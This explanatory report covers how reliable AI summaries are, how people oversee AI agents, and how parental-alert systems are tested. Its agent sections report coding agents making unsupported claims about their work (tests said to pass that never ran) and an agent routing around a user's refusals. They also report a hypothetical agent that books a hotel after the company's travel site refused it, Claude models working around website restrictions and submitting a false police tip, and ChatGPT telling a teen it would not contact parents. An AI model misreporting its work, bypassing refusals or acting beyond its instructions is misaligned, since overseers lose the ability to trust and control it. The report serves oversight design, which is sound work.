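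**Stated uncertainty.** Apple put its remaining summaries in italics and added a warning that they might contain mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. A warning on every summary doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. A note such as "She may have been joking" is more useful because it applies to one claim. But a model that misses the joke won't add the note, and these studies don't show how well models can identify which of their own claims are unreliable.

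Preserving the uncertainty already in the log is easier. A summarizer can keep the date, the past tense and the words "she wrote that". Peters and Chin-Yee found models dropping limits of this sort. They also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The company that runs the summarizer can change that setting at no cost.

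**Using a second model to check summaries** is the remedy with the most evidence, and the results are mixed. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models whether each summary distorted or invented anything. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would give 50%. If it was equally accurate on sound and faulty summaries, it would have passed about a third of the faulty ones.

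The checkers' performance depended heavily on the kind of error. GPT-5 scored 83% at noticing that a summary had skipped a turn, 71% at noticing a wrong speaker and 55% at noticing a changed meaning. The other three models were close to guessing on changed meanings, which would include a lost negation or a joke reported as a threat. Scores on these errors were low partly because the annotators were stricter about them than the models seem to be, but a person should still read the original exchange when a summary reports a threat.

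Checking for omissions looks more promising. Lin and colleagues used doctors' summaries of 5,000 hospital stays to train a model to recognize which sentences in a patient's notes doctors tend to include. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences a doctor is most likely to use. A second AI model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers them, and the system lists those it leaves out.

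Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 patients. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that asked a general-purpose model what was important. Each check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. More than 40% of the suggestions were wrong by the same standard, but a doctor can read ten sentences quickly.

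The same thing would be hard to build for parents. It would take thousands of children's chat logs, each summarized by someone who knew what mattered, and those people would have to read the children's private conversations. In a cruder version that needs no such collection, a designer lists things a report must never leave out, such as lost sleep, self-harm or an adult asking for pictures. A second model then searches the whole log for each one and compares what it finds with the summary. It will produce false alarms, but an unnecessary line in a weekly summary bothers a parent much less than an unnecessary alert at night.

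A company, or a school with a trained reviewer, can compare a random sample of summaries with the full transcripts each month. The reviewer should read the transcript first and note what matters, because someone who starts with the summary will tend to look for what is already in it. The sample must include weeks in which the summary reported nothing of concern, because a problem left out of those summaries could otherwise go unnoticed.

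Checking a sample of summaries against their transcripts is more practical for large organizations. If a reviewer checks 60 summaries and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. At 50 minutes per transcript, the check takes about 50 hours. A company could easily spare that time, but one counselor with thirty pupils could not. Sampling also misses errors in the summaries that aren't checked, and it lets a stranger read some people's logs.

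Readers should know whether a person has checked what they are reading. Meers and colleagues gave carers in England a description of a social care assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the result, or used the tool with no mention of checking. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings of the whole process fell sharply on nearly every measure in the third version. When the social worker checked the AI tool's notes, carers rated the process as more transparent than with handwritten notes, but less private. A company might be tempted to imply that it does more checking than it does. "No person has checked this summary" is less comforting, but a father who reads it has a good reason to ask his daughter before he acts.

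**Review by the monitored person.** Only the girl knows both what she typed and what she meant. If she sees the summary a day before her father does, she can say that she was joking about the friend and that the soldier's diary was homework. She would catch most of the errors in the table within a minute, including the changes in meaning that AI checkers miss.

She is much less likely to report that the summary left out her three nights without sleep. She may also call an accurate line false because it embarrasses her. So it is better to let her add a comment but not delete anything, and to have a trained reviewer look at the log if she disputes something serious.

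Medical research may provide direct evidence on this remedy. Researchers at the University of Oxford plan to have groups of patients and family doctors review recordings of appointments and compare AI summaries of them with the doctors' own notes. Patients and doctors may well notice different omissions, and a parent and a teenager probably would too.

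## Reporting an AI agent's actions to the person responsible for it

When an AI agent does a task, usually nobody else is there who could later correct the record, as a teenager can when she reads a summary of her own chats. The full trace may run to hundreds of steps, and most people read only the agent's own account. A bad summary of a chat can do harm once someone reads it, for example by leading a father to accuse his daughter unfairly, but an agent's work has effects before anyone reads about it. An agent that misread a request to book travel may already have paid for the flights.

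### The agent's account of its own work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' closing messages with what the agents had done in 5,851 recorded sessions with software developers. A session could leave three records: the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its closing message. The agent writes the plan and the message, but the software that runs it records the log.

The researchers sorted every planned step, action and claim into six types, such as reading a file, changing a file or running a command. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing message made four claims. The finding that closing messages refer to only about one action in eleven overstates how much they leave out, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The claim "I updated all 12 price lists" would count as reporting only one update. A message with four claims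 could match at most 7% of 59 actions, and matching all of them would take 59 claims, which is more than a manager would want to read.

When researchers checked 99 claims that agents had made about their own work, they found support in the log for only 36. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, but the log showed no test being run. Another wrote that it had sent its changes to the team's shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such step. Others gave figures, such as 62 new tests, that nothing in the log confirmed.

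Simple text matching couldn't settle any of these 99 claims, so they don't give an overall error rate. An automated check of all the claims found no support for 35.3%, but an AI model made more than half of those judgments. On the 99 claims, the model agreed with the human verdict only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favor. The researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. Their study shows that agents make unsupported claims in ordinary use, but not how often.

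It also shows that an agent's closing message can match its plan more closely than its actions, which matters to anyone who approves a plan in advance. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test. It reads the file and changes it, then does both again, but never runs the test. Its closing message says that it read the file, changed it and tested it. All three claims match the plan in order, but only two match the log, so the message scores 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. A positive score means the message is closer to the plan than to the actions.

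Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median score was zero and 39% of scores were positive. Scores tended to be higher when agents strayed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average, which is often sensible because plans change as work goes on. The score is based only on the types of step and their order, so a high score doesn't prove that a report was false. Still, a report that matches the plan a manager approved doesn't prove that the agent followed the plan.

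About a third of the claims described an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could mark any such claim when the log contains no action that checked it. In a travel booking, the software would mark "the hotel is confirmed" unless the agent had opened a confirmation.

### What people miss in the full trace

An overseer who distrusts the closing message can open the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well that works in three studies with 12 participants each. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in all, who all worked at a large technology firm and knew about agents.

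In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent browses the web. The tool lists each step in text, with summaries and screenshots. Each participant gave the agent three tasks to do at once. Together, the participants and the agent got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, five of ten searches for tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

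The errors were small. In the bad pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In six cases of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one of them because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

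Understanding these errors takes no technical knowledge. A parent would immediately see why a guessed ticket price is a problem if something drew their attention to it.

The second study tried three ways of doing that. Participants looked at tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether its answers were right. The researchers made the displays by hand:

- A flowchart showed the main steps in order.
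- A "citation" display explained the answer in prose, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A "specification" display listed what the answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had satisfied it, and what the agent had assumed.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants spent almost nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others.

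Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, which helps explain why the flowchart did poorly. An agent can visit the right museum's website, open the right page and copy the wrong price, and a chart of those steps will look fine. Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and one preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

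The third study combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement or an assumption opened the matching step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the averages in the paper:

| | Original trace | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
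| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught as many wrong answers with the original trace as with the new display. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had rejected with the original trace. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true rise could be close to zero.

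The display may have raised confidence because its green check marks were based on the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a check mark. Participants also tended to verify what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

The new display may also be better than it looked. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life. A busy manager probably wouldn't either, so 13 out of 24 may overstate what people catch in practice. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5. Newer agents would probably make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes aren't any easier to spot in a long trace.

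### Tying claims to evidence

A display can also take the overseer directly to the evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters and searches, and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the wrong location highlighted on the page and correct it there.

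The researchers first went through 96 recorded agent runs by hand. The average run had about 12 steps, but only three helped to check the answer. The others were failed attempts, repeated searches and scrolling. HANSEL uses an AI model to find the useful pages, and it found 86% of those the researchers had marked. It missed about one in seven, and users have no particular reason to look for a missing page.

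Fourteen people from a university tested HANSEL. Half came from computing or engineering and half from other fields, such as business, law and journalism. Eight had used chatbots but not their agent modes, so these eight were the closest to non-expert overseers. Each person checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and could correct any mistakes. For comparison, they also used a display that showed the answer, links to sources and the full trace.

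When participants got the answer right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They submitted the right answer in 82.1% of cases with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some people only checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, the same mistake people made with the flowchart.

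**AgentGUI** is for people who run several agents at once. It shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office and sorts each agent's trace into separate views of activity, time, files and commands. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about recorded runs, using the tool for one run and an existing dashboard for another. The paper doesn't give their backgrounds, but the tool is for researchers and developers, and the runs involved training an image classifier and improving instructions for an AI model.

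Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the old dashboard, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. One person scored only 50% with the old dashboard, and without that score its average would be about 84%. The questions tested whether people could find facts in a trace, such as how the agent had spent its time. Finding a fact is easier than noticing that an agent has done something wrong, so the 93% doesn't show how many errors people would catch.

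AgentGUI can also have a second AI model check the agent's work. This model turns the task into a list of requirements and looks for evidence of each one in the files the agent produced. In one test, small agents had to create 15 files from a made-up patient's records. A single check raised the share of completed work from 44% to 78% for one agent and from 92% to 98% for the most capable one. The score counted only whether the files existed, but a check like this could still show a non-expert overseer that something is missing without anyone reading the trace.

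In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) recommend **checking each step as it happens**. They built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It explains what it did, shows the formula and the cells it used, and lets the user correct just that step. Users can also try an alternative without losing the original.

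Sixteen people with Excel experience, 12 of them graduate students and the rest working in financial analysis, tried both Pista and a version of the agent that did everything at once and then summarized it. With Pista, they completed 53% of the required parts of the task and noticed an average of 2.1 problems per session, compared with 50% and 1.75 with the other version. The clearest gain was in how well participants understood what the agent had done and why, as their explanations contained about 50% more details with Pista.

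Sabouri and colleagues argue that people oversee an agent better by taking part in its work than by reviewing the result. The differences in performance were small, so they support this claim only weakly. Taking part also uses the time that the agent was meant to save. One participant said that trusting Pista more had made thorough checking seem less necessary, an effect that could cancel out the benefit of taking part.

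Here are the four tests of new displays side by side:

| Test | Participants | Time, new and old | Accuracy, new and old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology-firm employees | 221 and 233 seconds per answer | 77% and 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 university recruits, half from non-technical fields | 130 and 168 seconds per correct answer | 82% and 75% |
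| Zhao and colleagues | 8 people, backgrounds not given | 90 and 145 seconds per question | 93% and 80% |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 12 graduate students and 4 finance professionals | not compared | 53% and 50% of the task |

The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't show which display is best. No study recruited parents or caseworkers, or managers whose own money was at stake. Better displays seem to save time, but there is much less evidence that they help people catch an agent's errors. In two of the studies, they also made people more confident.

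### Authority and recourse

Even engineers don't want to read about everything an agent does. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed. Practitioners seem to want a record they can consult when something goes wrong.

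Two of the interviewees had problems that a list of actions wouldn't resolve. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The other refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The user couldn't tell whether the agent was still complying with the refusals. Both users needed to compare what the agent did with what they had allowed.

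Publicly available descriptions of agents rarely make that comparison easy. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 of them, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded what each one explained clearly:

| Explained clearly | Sources, out of 63 |
| --- | --- |
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
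| What record its actions leave | 37 |
| What the agent has authority to do | 17 |
| When someone can stop it before a consequential action | 6 |
| Who or what checks the work independently | 4 |
| How to undo or repair a mistake | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Many more sources touched on these subjects without giving enough detail, including 38 that partly described how to recover from a mistake. One researcher did most of the classification, and the review used sources chosen for their detail. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish. So the review shows what people outside those companies can find out, including most overseers who are choosing an agent.

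Shi and DiFranzo use an airline booking to show when an agent should consult a person. Just before paying, the agent should show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travelers' names and any restrictions. "Shall I proceed?" is too vague. Asking at every step doesn't work either. Salerno and colleagues cite the makers of Claude Code, a coding agent, who report that users approve 93% of its requests for permission. A person is likely to think more about one detailed question before an irreversible payment than about 20 brief ones.

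A mistake can also affect someone who never used the agent, such as a passenger whose ticket it cancelled. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action a reference number and preparing different views of the same record. The passenger would see only the action that affected them, who was responsible for it and how to get it corrected.

### A one-page report for a manager

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent, "Book flights and a hotel for Ruth and Owen for the Denver trade fair, March 9 to 11. Keep it under $2,000." Half an hour later, the agent writes, "I've booked Ruth and Owen's flights and hotel for the trade fair. The total is $1,818, which is within your budget." All of that is true. A better report would look like this:

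| Part | Entry | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions for you | By 2:20 p.m. tomorrow: is the flight home too early? It leaves at 4:10 p.m. on March 11, and the fair may still be open. By March 6: do you want to keep a hotel that exceeds the company's limit? | fare rules; hotel terms |
| Request | "Book flights and a hotel for Ruth and Owen for the Denver trade fair, March 9 to 11. Keep it under $2,000." | your message |
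| Assumptions | The fair closes at noon on the last day, as it did last year. The agent could not find this year's timetable. Nobody needs to check a bag. | last year's timetable |
| Irreversible actions | The agent emailed the fair's organizers to register both travelers and gave them Owen's cell phone number. The flights become nonrefundable at 2:20 p.m. tomorrow. | copy of the email; fare rules |
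| Money spent | Flights $824, hotel $944, booking fees $50. Total: $1,818. | receipts; company card record |
| Exceptions | The company's travel site refused the hotel because it costs $236 a night and the limit is $200. The agent then booked it on the hotel's own site. | saved copy of the refusal |

The manager can read this in about a minute. The decisions come first because one of them is due tomorrow, and she may not get to the rest today.

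The report should depend as little as possible on the agent's own account. Software can compare the amounts on the receipts with the card record. It can also find irreversible actions by searching the log for payments, sent messages, submitted forms and deletions. Reporting "$1,818, according to the company card" instead of "budget: met" would also avoid the problem with the green check marks, because the manager could check the figure.

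The assumptions are harder to collect because an agent may not record them. A second AI model could compare each booking with the request and list every detail the request left open. It would find dozens, including the airline, the seats and the type of bed. The report should include only those that could cost money, cause someone to miss something or affect a person who wasn't consulted. The manager needs to see these choices because people make them differently. In the aquarium study, three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price.

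Each piece of evidence should be a saved copy, with a link to the live page where that helps. A live page shows today's fare, but the manager may need to see the fare and conditions the agent accepted. HANSEL reopens live pages, which works well for checking an apartment search.

Ruth and Owen need a shorter version with their flights, their hotel and the name of someone who can change the bookings. Owen's copy should also include a note that the agent gave out his phone number.

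No one has tested this layout, and it could create false confidence, as the displays in the studies did. A blank "exceptions" row would be especially risky. Writing "The software found no refused requests or error messages" is safer than writing "none", because the manager can see what the software looked for.

### What should not wait for the report

The manager should have learned about the hotel booking before reading the rest of the report, because the company's travel site had rejected the booking and the agent found a way around that. Anthropic describes similar behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by U.S. government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended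 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police didn't hear about it from Anthropic for two months, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion for those two months.

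If the company that built the model can take that long, an office manager who skims a monthly summary is unlikely to do better. Judging whether a tip about a murder is false can take a detective. Noticing that an agent has sent something to the police when nobody asked it to is much easier, and software can do it with a simple rule. A manager should hear immediately if an agent:

- contacts the police, a court, a government agency or an emergency service without an instruction to do so
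- sends a message, form or file to anyone outside the organization whom the task didn't involve
- gets around a refusal, a spending limit or a block
- deletes something or spends money in a way that no one can reverse and no one approved

These conditions are narrow because the manager would ignore alerts that came too often. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, commands that can't be undone averaged about one per five sessions. Many were probably part of the job. Alerting the manager to every one would make it hard to notice the few that nobody had asked for.

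For the false tip, the alert could have read:

> The agent has submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Nobody asked it to contact the police, and nobody has checked whether the tip is true. We have stopped the agent. Please call the police now to withdraw the tip. The exact text it sent is below.

Holding the form until a person approves it would be better still. The software around the agent has to do this, since an agent that works around other restrictions might also work around an instruction to ask first. An agent that works overnight might then wait until morning for an answer, and a cheap fare could disappear in the meantime. The delay has no drawback when the form is a tip to the police that nobody requested.

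The police also needed a way to find out where the tip came from. An organization could require its agents to put a contact name and a reference number on every form they submit. An officer who doubted a tip could then call the contact the same day, and the contact could use the reference number to find the action in the log.

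## Testing whether the reports work

For an alert to help Daniel's mother keep him safe, software must pick out his message, the alert must reach her the same evening, she must understand what to do, and doing it must help. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, so each needs its own test.

| Question | How it could fail for Daniel | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the system detect the case? | It scores his message too low | Send messages that should produce an alert; look for misses among logs that produced none |
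| Does the message arrive in time? | His mother gets the alert on Saturday | Record the times of the message, the alert and the first response |
| Does the reader understand it and choose well? | She takes his phone away and goes to bed | Give readers reports on cases with known answers |
| Does anyone end up better off? | He stops confiding in anyone | Compare people who got reports with similar people who didn't |

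If a detector catches 90% of children in need, 80% of those alerts arrive in time and 70% of the parents who get them respond well, only about half of the children get a good response (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). A company could truthfully advertise the 90% and still mislead parents about how well the whole system works.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and safeguards for accounts that ChatGPT treats as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI also said it would add eating disorders to the topics covered by its safety notifications to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two ways Common Sense Media tested these notifications.

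One test tried to find out when a parent gets a notification. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before chatting. They posed as four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. None triggered a notification, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

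The other test ran for weeks on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Notices to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| When they came | three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message | within an hour of testing on the subject |

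Neither of the notices sent after the launch included the time of the conversation. OpenAI sent no further notices as the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. On one linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it wouldn't contact parents, even though notifications were on. A teenager who believed that and then learned a parent had been alerted would have good reason to feel deceived.

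The Institute concluded that notifications seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one message is. After reading a draft, OpenAI offered another explanation for the silent accounts, which was that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can get notifications. It later added this to a help page. The Institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its interpretation.

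Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes an OpenAI representative, who said the delay comes from identity checks when a parent first asks to link the accounts. The representative said that the checks are often much faster, and that OpenAI has committed to notifying parents in under an hour once they are finished. The checks are sensible, since linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous, but a parent who links the accounts because they are worried about tonight needs to know that the alerts aren't working yet. A line such as "Alerts will start by 9 p.m." would be enough.

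OpenAI's reply could explain why the newest accounts produced no notices, and perhaps why one notice came three hours late, if the testers had only just linked that account. It doesn't explain why another notice came three days late, or why some accounts had still produced none after more than three hours.

The Institute's own explanation isn't established either. The two accounts that produced notices had a history of sensitive conversations, but they were also paid accounts, while the silent ones were free. They had also received hundreds of prompts, which gave the detector many more chances to flag something. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to make a first disclosure on an account that had been linked for months and used only for homework. Many real teenagers have an account like that. The Institute suspects that these accounts are no better protected than its new ones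 were, but it doesn't describe testing one.

The results have two smaller caveats. OpenAI didn't turn on eating-disorder notices until 10 September, so earlier conversations on that subject couldn't have triggered one. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from makers of products it evaluates, though it says they have no influence over what it publishes.

### Why alerts per prompt is a poor measure

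The alert rate of 0.4% (two alerts in 450 prompts) isn't a success rate, because 199 of the prompts didn't warrant even a crisis resource. The other 251 did, but a crisis resource can be as little as a suggestion to see a doctor, and some prompts concerned conditions such as mania that OpenAI hadn't said it would report to parents.

The bigger problem is that all 450 prompts came from one account, so they represent one child. Suppose a girl sends 250 messages in one terrible night, and her mother gets one alert ten minutes after the first message. The system has worked as it should, but the rate is again 0.4%. A system that sent the mother 250 alerts would score 100%, even though she would probably have muted it by the tenth alert.

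Counting episodes makes more sense, where an episode is one child, one danger and one period in which a parent should act. By that count, OpenAI did fairly well on the account used after the launch, sending one prompt notice about suicide and self-harm and another about disordered eating, though this is only one account. Testers also need to decide beforehand what starts a new episode, such as a teenager moving from thoughts of suicide to a plan. Otherwise, it is hard to say whether OpenAI was wrong not to send another notice.

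### What a dozen silent accounts can show

The new accounts are a better unit to count because each one represents a separate child, and a cautious count is 12. If the system sends a notification in a share *p* of such cases, the chance that none of the 12 accounts triggers one is (1 − *p*)¹². That chance is 1 in 4,096 if the system works half the time, and about 5%, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, if it works 22% of the time. The true alert rate could therefore be as high as 22%.

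That would still be a bad result for OpenAI, since a parent would hear nothing in 78% of cases where a teenager explicitly described a crisis. However, the calculation assumes that the accounts were independent, and they may not have been. The limit rises quickly as the number of independent accounts falls:

| Independent accounts, all silent | Highest alert rate that fits |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 5% |
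| 12 | 22% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 3 | 63% |

The testers used only four characters across the 12 accounts. If the detector responds mostly to the character's story, 12 accounts provide little more evidence than four would. If only three of the accounts had been linked for over three hours, only those three are evidence that alerts fail on a fully set-up account. The Institute doesn't say how many had been linked that long, and that number would be the most useful addition to the results. If a single cause prevented alerts on every account, such as a feature that stays off until identity checks finish, the whole test is one observation about that feature.

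The test is therefore good evidence that a parent couldn't rely on alerts soon after linking an account, but weaker evidence about alerts for an account linked last year.

By the same arithmetic, if OpenAI tried 12 accounts and all 12 produced an alert, it could still be missing up to 22% of cases. As with checking summaries, it would need about 60 successes in a row, on accounts that differed in age, history and wording, to bring that below 5%.

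### Testing readers on cases with known answers

Most evidence on how parents respond to alerts is self-reported. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, 2025) reports a survey of 217 parents who had recently received an alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. For 32% of them, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. Parents felt nervous and sad, and many blamed themselves. They commonly told the child they loved them, asked to hear more and talked about mental health. Seventy-two percent said the alert had brought them closer to their child.

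These answers are encouraging and count against the fear that most parents will punish the child. But the analysis excluded 73 of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey because they weren't worried at all after reading the alert, which probably removed many of the false alarms. If the alert brought none of those 73 closer to their child, the figure falls from 72% to 54%. The survey also didn't include the children, who might have described the same conversations differently. And since nobody outside the company has checked the alerts, the survey can't show whether parents responded appropriately to what was really going on.

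A test with invented cases can, because the right answer is known. It might work like this:

1. Write 12 logs of realistic length. In six of them, someone should act, as with Daniel. In the other six, nobody needs to, as with the pupil who is moving to Ohio. Before the test, several clinicians agree on the right decision for each.
2. Recruit 40 parents who have no technical training.
3. Give each parent six cases as reports and six as full transcripts, with three cases needing action in each set. Half of the parents get the formats the other way around, so every case appears in both forms but nobody sees the same case twice.
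4. After each case, the parent chooses between doing nothing, talking this week, talking tonight and calling for help now. Record the choice, the time taken and the parent's confidence from 1 to 7.

Parents should get ten minutes for each transcript, because few would spend longer at home. The transcript is an imperfect comparison, since people overlook things in transcripts too. A separate group with unlimited time would show how much of the difficulty comes from the time limit.

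Invented results might look like this:

| | Transcript | Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right decision when someone should act | 70 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| Right decision when nobody needs to | 100 of 120 | 85 of 120 |
| Average time | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Overall, parents were right 71% of the time with transcripts and 75% with reports. That difference could easily be chance, because the margin of error is about eight percentage points. But it is the net result of two larger changes. With reports, parents acted correctly in 25 more of the cases that needed action, but overreacted in 15 more of the cases that didn't. A designer who knew both figures might make the reports of harmless activity sound calmer.

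The last row would also be a warning, because displays of AI agents' work have made people more confident but no more accurate, and a short, tidy report about a child could do the same.

Some of the reports in the test should contain deliberate mistakes, such as leaving out the girl's three sleepless nights or presenting a joke as a threat, because in normal use nobody knows how many mistakes readers miss. The same design works for managers if action traces replace the chat logs and half of the traces contain planted problems, such as the monthly paper order.

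In this kind of test, parents judge a stranger's child at a desk. They are calmer than a parent reading about their own child at night, but they also know less about the child. Dropping cases on which clinicians disagree makes the test easier than real life, so a few of those cases are worth keeping and analyzing separately.

### Do the alerts save lives?

Parents and schools buy monitoring software mainly to prevent deaths, but RAND researchers wrote in Time that they had found hardly any evidence beyond anecdotes that it saves lives.

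*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025) tries to fill that gap. Beacon scans what pupils do on school devices and accounts, and alerts staff to signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The study compares 65 counties where schools used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in both groups before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference was still statistically significant after adjustment for population and region.

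According to the study, its results allow only limited conclusions about whether Beacon caused that difference. If it did, Beacon would be one of the most effective suicide prevention measures available.

It isn't clear how independent the study is. GoGuardian (2025) promoted the result to schools in a post with a footnote that begins "We analyzed county-level youth suicide data", which suggests that the company took part. But the post also refers to "researchers" as if they were other people, so it doesn't show who did the analysis or paid for it. Either way, the company would be the obvious source of data on which counties used Beacon and for how long. A school considering the software should ask who chose the 65 counties and whether "sustained use" was defined before anyone looked at the deaths.

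The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. Suppose both groups had 10 youth suicides per 100,000 before the pandemic, and afterwards the control counties had 11 and the Beacon counties had 8.1. The control rate rose by 1 and the Beacon rate fell by 1.9, so the method attributes a reduction of 2.9 to Beacon. This is correct only if the rate in the Beacon counties would also have risen by 1 without the software.

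There are good reasons to doubt that. Schools that choose to buy Beacon may also be taking other steps to prevent suicide. Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon in 2020, and then had none for four years, according to The Pitch. If the true risk had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a death would be about 1 in 3,000, so something probably changed. But the district had also started a communitywide mental health task force and taught students coping skills, and its former director of counseling, Tracy Clements, doesn't give the software full credit.

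Timing can also make results like Neosho's misleading. A district is most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad few years, and the next few years will tend to be better whatever it does. If Neosho's long-term average was one death every two years and nothing changed, it would still have about a 14% chance of going four years without one.

Even so, one alert there may well have saved a student's life. Clements got it within weeks of starting, after a student searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. A county comparison could be wrong about the size of the benefit even if there were many such cases.

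The size of the reported effect is a reason for caution. A county's suicide rate includes young people whose schools don't use Beacon. If schools monitored half of a county's young people and the rate among the rest stayed the same, Beacon would have to prevent 53% of suicides among monitored pupils to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. But some pupils who die by suicide write nothing on a school device beforehand, and some alerts get no useful response.

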